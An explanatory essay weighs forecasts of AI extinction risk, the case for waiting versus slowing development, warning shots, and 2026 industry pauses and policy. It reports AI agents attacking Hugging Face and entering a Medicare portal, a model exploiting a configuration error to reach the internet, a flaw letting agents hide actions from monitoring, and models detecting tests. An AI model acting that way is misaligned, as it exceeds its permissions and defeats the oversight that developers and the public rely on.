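The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases in the past. An insurer knows how often drivers like the applicant have crashed, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

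A forecaster can instead calculate the risk from a theory that people trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid hits. They can also calculate, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and government, for which there is no comparable theory.

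That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction, tried to persuade one another. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

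| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

Nor could we tell whom to trust from a good record on other questions, they argue, because scoring hardly penalises exaggerating small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. Even on those events, the exact forecaster's expected advantage is only about 0.01 on a common scoring rule, so the average advantage is about 0.0001 per forecast. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root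 of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

This result depends on testing the forecasters mostly on ordinary events. Suppose the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand independent events whose real chance was one in a million. He would expect about ten to happen, but probably none would, which would show that his estimates were too high. But a forecaster who passed such a test on floods or plane crashes might still be badly wrong about AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

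Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. A reader commenting on their essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such complaints by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a principle about government and not a reason to think the risk is low.

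People can also use numbers to find out why they disagree. If one person puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, each can estimate the chance of some earlier event, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a country's power grid for a day, and say how much it would change their mind. Whether the event happens will then be evidence for one of their views. Combined forecasts have worked for some events without close precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still denying that it would happen.

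The Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. For AI, the reply works best for events that can be observed and checked in the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of nearer milestones. An estimate such as a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is mainly evidence that some informed people are worried. A government cannot base a fine calculation of costs and benefits on that estimate or on one of 0.38%.

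### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. It presents this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

The prediction depends on the difference between what AI models can do and how much they have changed the world. In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and their spread through society, each of which moves at its own pace. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's use to lag decades behind its capabilities, because organisations and regulators can change only so fast. They also deny that AGI is a milestone, since they think no capability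 threshold will bring sudden effects.

This is a good reason not to assume that a capability will have its effects as soon as it appears. A model that can diagnose illness does not replace doctors the same year. But the argument is weaker for AI research, where the same company invents and uses the model, and no regulator has to approve each use. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. A criminal who uses a model to attack a network doesn't wait for institutions to adapt either. Effects that are gradual at first may also speed up later.

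Kapoor's view had not obviously changed by November 2026. He welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work, and said researchers needed to do much more to understand it fully.

### What if there is no single edge?

A society could become so fragile that an ordinary shock destroys it, a danger that the image of a cliff doesn't capture well. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In the decisive type, a very powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative type, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

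Her example is an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Criminals break into homes and power grids through connected devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who distrust every source of information are harder to organise against a cyberattack. No single system has tried to take over, and a society in better condition could have dealt with any one of these problems.

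The hazard rate can rise steeply on such a path even if shocks don't become more frequent. Suppose a serious shock has a 10% chance of happening each year. If a healthy society fails to recover from one shock in a thousand, the hazard rate is 0.01% a year. If years of damage raise the failure rate to one in twenty, the hazard rate rises fiftyfold to 0.5% a year. Someone who watched only for powerful AI, or only counted shocks, would miss this increase.

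Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and she doesn't estimate how likely the problems are to reinforce one another instead of provoking repairs. Societies have recovered from mass unemployment and war. Her diagram allows for partial recoveries, but the damage grows overall because she assumes it does. The last step is the weakest, because a collapse from which people can never recover is much harder to bring about than a long crisis.

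Sienicki and Sienicki describe another path without an edge, in which people gradually hand important decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. No disaster need happen, and people might remain healthy and rich. They account for it with a separate term:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss if catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

In an invented example, a sudden catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of being permanent, which gives a 0.5% risk of a permanent catastrophe. A 2% chance of losing control gradually raises the total risk to 2.5%, so an estimate that considered only sudden catastrophes would omit four fifths of it.

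Handing decisions to AI becomes dangerous when nobody keeps the skills, legal powers or working alternatives needed to change course. An airline that relies on an autopilot has lost little while its pilots can still fly, and the same is true of a government that can still replace or overrule its AI systems. A task horizon doesn't measure whether people can still change course, so the pace of progress in capability doesn't show how far the gradual path has advanced.

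## Is there time to wait before acting on AI?

A person can believe that the present course of AI leads to harm and still prefer to act later. In ten years, researchers will know more about the systems that worry them and may have better tools for controlling them. Doctors make a similar choice when they watch a slow-growing tumour instead of operating. Waiting is a mistake if the harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime, and nobody knows when that would happen with AI.

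### An asteroid due in 2069

In his reply to Ng, Russell argues that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the harm is due. In his example, astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He expects that people would start a worldwide emergency project straight away rather than wait until 2068, because they can't say in advance how much time they need.

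Not knowing how long the work will take is a reason to start early. Suppose deflecting the asteroid is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 40 years. People who start by 2029 will finish in time in all three cases. The chance of finishing in time is two in three if they start in 2049, and one in three if they start in 2059. The average is about 23 years, but people who relied on that average and started in 2045 would still have a one in three chance of being too late.

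The principle does not always require immediate action. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, astronomers kept observing it, and nobody launched a mission to deflect it. They were right to wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few more nights of observation were enough to show that it was very unlikely.

Russell's asteroid is certain to hit unless somebody deflects it. With AI, people are unsure whether the harm will come, when, and how long a solution would take, and no observation will settle these questions within weeks. His principle refutes the claim that a distant harm needs no work yet, but how much work such a harm needs now depends on what people would gain by waiting.

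### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did. Many competing suppliers would sell similar systems. The systems' abilities would improve gradually, no faster than customers could use them, and people would mostly deal with problems as they appeared.

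On this view, AI systems will help and harm people mainly by taking over roles that people now fill, such as supplier, employer or soldier, and competition already limits the harm anyone can do in those roles. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. A system that ran a whole company or army could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but Hanson compares this to a coup, which people already know how to guard against. Where one owner's loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with a car or a nuclear power plant, he thinks liability insurance is enough.

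He gives two reasons for leaving most work on controlling AI until later. First, people have usually controlled a system by knowing in detail how it does its tasks, and nobody knows this about systems that do not exist yet. Second, money invested now will pay for more research later. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a sum grows more than fourfold in 30 years.

Hanson also says his argument would fail if one team's system suddenly became able to overwhelm everyone else, because there would be no series of smaller problems to learn from. He doubts that this will happen, because innovation has rarely come in such large jumps, and jumps in particular fields average out into smooth progress overall. He doesn't mind small groups preparing for the unlikely case, but he is puzzled that many experts reject that scenario and still treat early work on AI control as urgent.

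Overall progress can be smooth even when the one ability that matters for a particular harm jumps. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, yet Anthropic's models became far better at attacking browser software in the two months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Insurance also works poorly for the largest harms. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that ended civilisation, and a developer that will never have to pay for such a harm has less reason to prevent it.

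Hanson's point about detail is stronger, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a leading advocate of slowing down, now accepts that it used to hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying misalignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks it would be wrong to wait now, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

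### When is it worth waiting a year?

Suppose the present path of AI development has a 5% chance of leading to a harm of 1,000 units, and that slowing development always averts the harm but causes a loss of 1 unit. People can slow down now, or wait a year and learn for certain whether the path is dangerous. But if it is dangerous, there is a probability q that by then it will be too late to avert the harm.

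Slowing down now costs 1. Waiting costs nothing in the 95% of cases in which the path is safe. In the other 5%, people either lose 1,000 because it is too late or pay 1 to slow down:

expected cost of waiting = 0.05 × (1,000 × q + 1 × (1 − q)) = 0.05 + 49.95q

This is less than 1 only if q is below 0.95 ÷ 49.95, or about 1.9%. So with these figures, people should wait only if they are more than 98% sure that a dangerous path would still leave them time to stop a year from now.

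The value of q depends on forecasts of AI progress and on how long stopping takes. If the point of no return on a dangerous path is equally likely to fall in any of the next 50 years, q is 2% and the two choices are almost equally good. If the range is 500 years instead, q is 0.2% and waiting is clearly better. Somebody who thinks AI systems could take over within the next year or so would put q far above the limit.

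With c for the cost of slowing down, H for the cost of the harm and p for the chance that the path leads to it, the general rule is:

waiting is better if q < c(1 − p) ÷ (p(H − c))

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| The chance of harm is 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament | 3.2% |
| The chance of harm is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 26% |
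| Slowing down costs 10 | 19% |
| Slowing down averts the harm only half the time | 3.8% |
| The year has only an even chance of revealing the truth, and people slow down if it doesn't | 1.0% |

If the chance of harm is 0.1% or less, waiting is better however large q is, because the expected harm is no greater than the loss from slowing down.

Every input is disputable, and the cost of slowing down may be the hardest to agree on because it includes the benefits people would lose. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, a cost of 1 in the example stands for 8 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. If a delay caused that many deaths, far more than anyone could reasonably expect, the cost of slowing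 down would be 7.5 and the limit would rise to 14%. Counting future generations would make the harm much larger and lower the limit again.

A serious accident can also destroy a technology's benefits. Russell observes that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. So people who want AI's benefits soon have their own reason to avoid an early disaster.

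The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that people will know the truth after a year. They may learn very little from a year of harmless models, as they did from GPT-2's harmlessness. They might then wait again, and if q is 1% every year, ten years of waiting give almost a 10% chance of being too late. Hanson's point about investment hardly matters over a single year. If waiting a year made slowing down 5% cheaper, the limit would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

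In another respect, the example is biased against waiting, because it assumes that slowing down always works. If only some AI developers slowed down, the others might overtake them, and slowing down could then sacrifice a great deal without averting anything.

### Would a clear warning come first?

Instead of waiting a fixed time, people could wait until something visibly goes wrong. The same limit applies, but q is now the chance that no clear warning comes in time or that people fail to act on it. Even if a warning were 99% likely, and an adequate response to it were also 99% likely, q would be 1.99%, slightly too high for waiting to be the better choice.

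One plan is to wait to act on AI until there is a warning shot, an event that raises the alarm before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this plan in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. They do not claim to know whether a warning shot will come, but they expect that it would probably be unclear and that people who had not prepared would make poor use of it.

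They contrast AI with the Apollo programme, arguing that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts aboard Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of NASA's seven later missions to land on the Moon succeeded.

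They also doubt that visible harm will grow in proportion to AI's capabilities. An AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence", they write, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would probably come from a weaker one, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say they had to hurry to build better AI for defence.

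Their main historical example is Covid-19. Some biosecurity experts had warned before 2020 about laboratory leaks and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic was an obvious occasion to restrict this research, whether or not a leak caused it, but as of August 2025 the research continued largely unhindered around the world. As an opposite case, they cite the US overthrow of Iraq's government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although it had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow the government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

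Other cases turned out better. Governments signed the ozone treaty about two years after scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica. This case still fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare, because governments had agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before that report. Yudkowsky and Soares also guard their view against some counterexamples by writing that if people did respond to a small AI disaster by stopping the race to superintelligence, it would probably be because those people were already starting to worry.

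### How quickly did people notice and stop in 2026?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

In a second case, which took longer to come out, OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The government was not told until 10 September.

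| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 11 July to 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI then announces that it is slowing its training | 20 July to 18 August | 29 days |
| The US government hears about the Medicare portal | 18 June to 10 September | 84 days |
| Congress acts on a bill for shutting down AI systems | Introduced 23 July | Still in committee on 26 November, after 126 days |

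OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days after that run started.

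OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences during the pause and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company now bars internet access while it trains these models.

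In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But in August it halted cybersecurity tests run with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. So the company still slows down at times, but outsiders can no longer predict when.

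These cases show that a developer can stop its own training within weeks of learning that something has gone wrong, but not that it could stop for a year or that its rivals would stop too. They also show that a developer can fail to notice a problem. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards in its products, though the two groups had not verified this.

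How much time people need depends on who has to stop. The record of 2026 suggests that a pause at one company would take a few weeks, while four months were not enough to pass a law. An international treaty could take much longer, since the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning about the ozone layer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

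A nine-day delay did little damage in July because the agents had limited abilities. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the same delay would do far more damage then.

### Who wanted to slow down?

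In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or briefly halt work on frontier models. By September, Amodei wanted developers to use that option. His essay that month links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and shares its slogan. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined the call.

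NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that Amodei favours checkpoints rather than an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, it could advance only if its developer had evidence that it was safe. Amodei says nobody in 2023 knew what to do with extra time. He would now use it to secure the places where models are trained, work on alignment, study what happens inside models and improve the tests.

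Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in September he implied the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models. His view fits Hanson's, since each company would look after its own systems. OpenAI's experience is evidence against this view. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to keep its pauses short.

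Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may no longer be the best sales pitch. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's June statement, recalls the old worries about GPT-2 and says it is convenient for a company to want its competitors to pause while its own revenue continues. Anthropic does have interests at stake. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published a second essay on slowing down. Such a motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it does not show that the warning is false.

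President Donald Trump refused to slow AI down. Basu (2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes" in *Washington's AI paralysis* and thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while Trump remained opposed. On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

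On the same day, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. If a company broke the accord under commercial pressure, the others would have to decide whether to keep honouring it.

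### Slow down or stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. But he wants developers to slow down for what he calls the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

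Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed incidents. UA.News adds that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by January. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks, so the delay is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast.

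Amodei also wants a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to work on its successors, except on safety. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei's proposal is nowhere near enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. He had first compared the proposal to slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop, but after reading the second essay he thought 85 was a fairer figure. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six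 more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so a 14-day wait for each comes to 84 days.

Whether the driver has to stop depends on how far he can see. With the brakes and reaction time assumed earlier, he needs about 82 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 75 metres from 85 and 35 metres from 50. If he can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 is enough, but slowing to 85 barely helps. If he can see only one metre, any speed above a slow walk is too fast. Developers face a similar limit, and Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about how well they can detect a dangerous ability before a model has it. Amodei's plan depends on tests that give enough warning, but some models already show signs of detecting when they are being tested.

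Mowshowitz accepts much of what Amodei proposes but not his reasons for rejecting a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it cannot. He thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei allows, and he wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. He also reports that the evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

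A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would save time, as it did for the astronomers who had decided to issue a warning at a 1% chance of impact. But neither OpenAI nor Amodei has proposed a number, so nobody can yet check whether a model has reached the point where its developer should stop.

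Congress may do more in 2027. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the attack that prompted it, which is the kind of poor response to a warning that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

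Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. What the new majority will do about AI is still unclear. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
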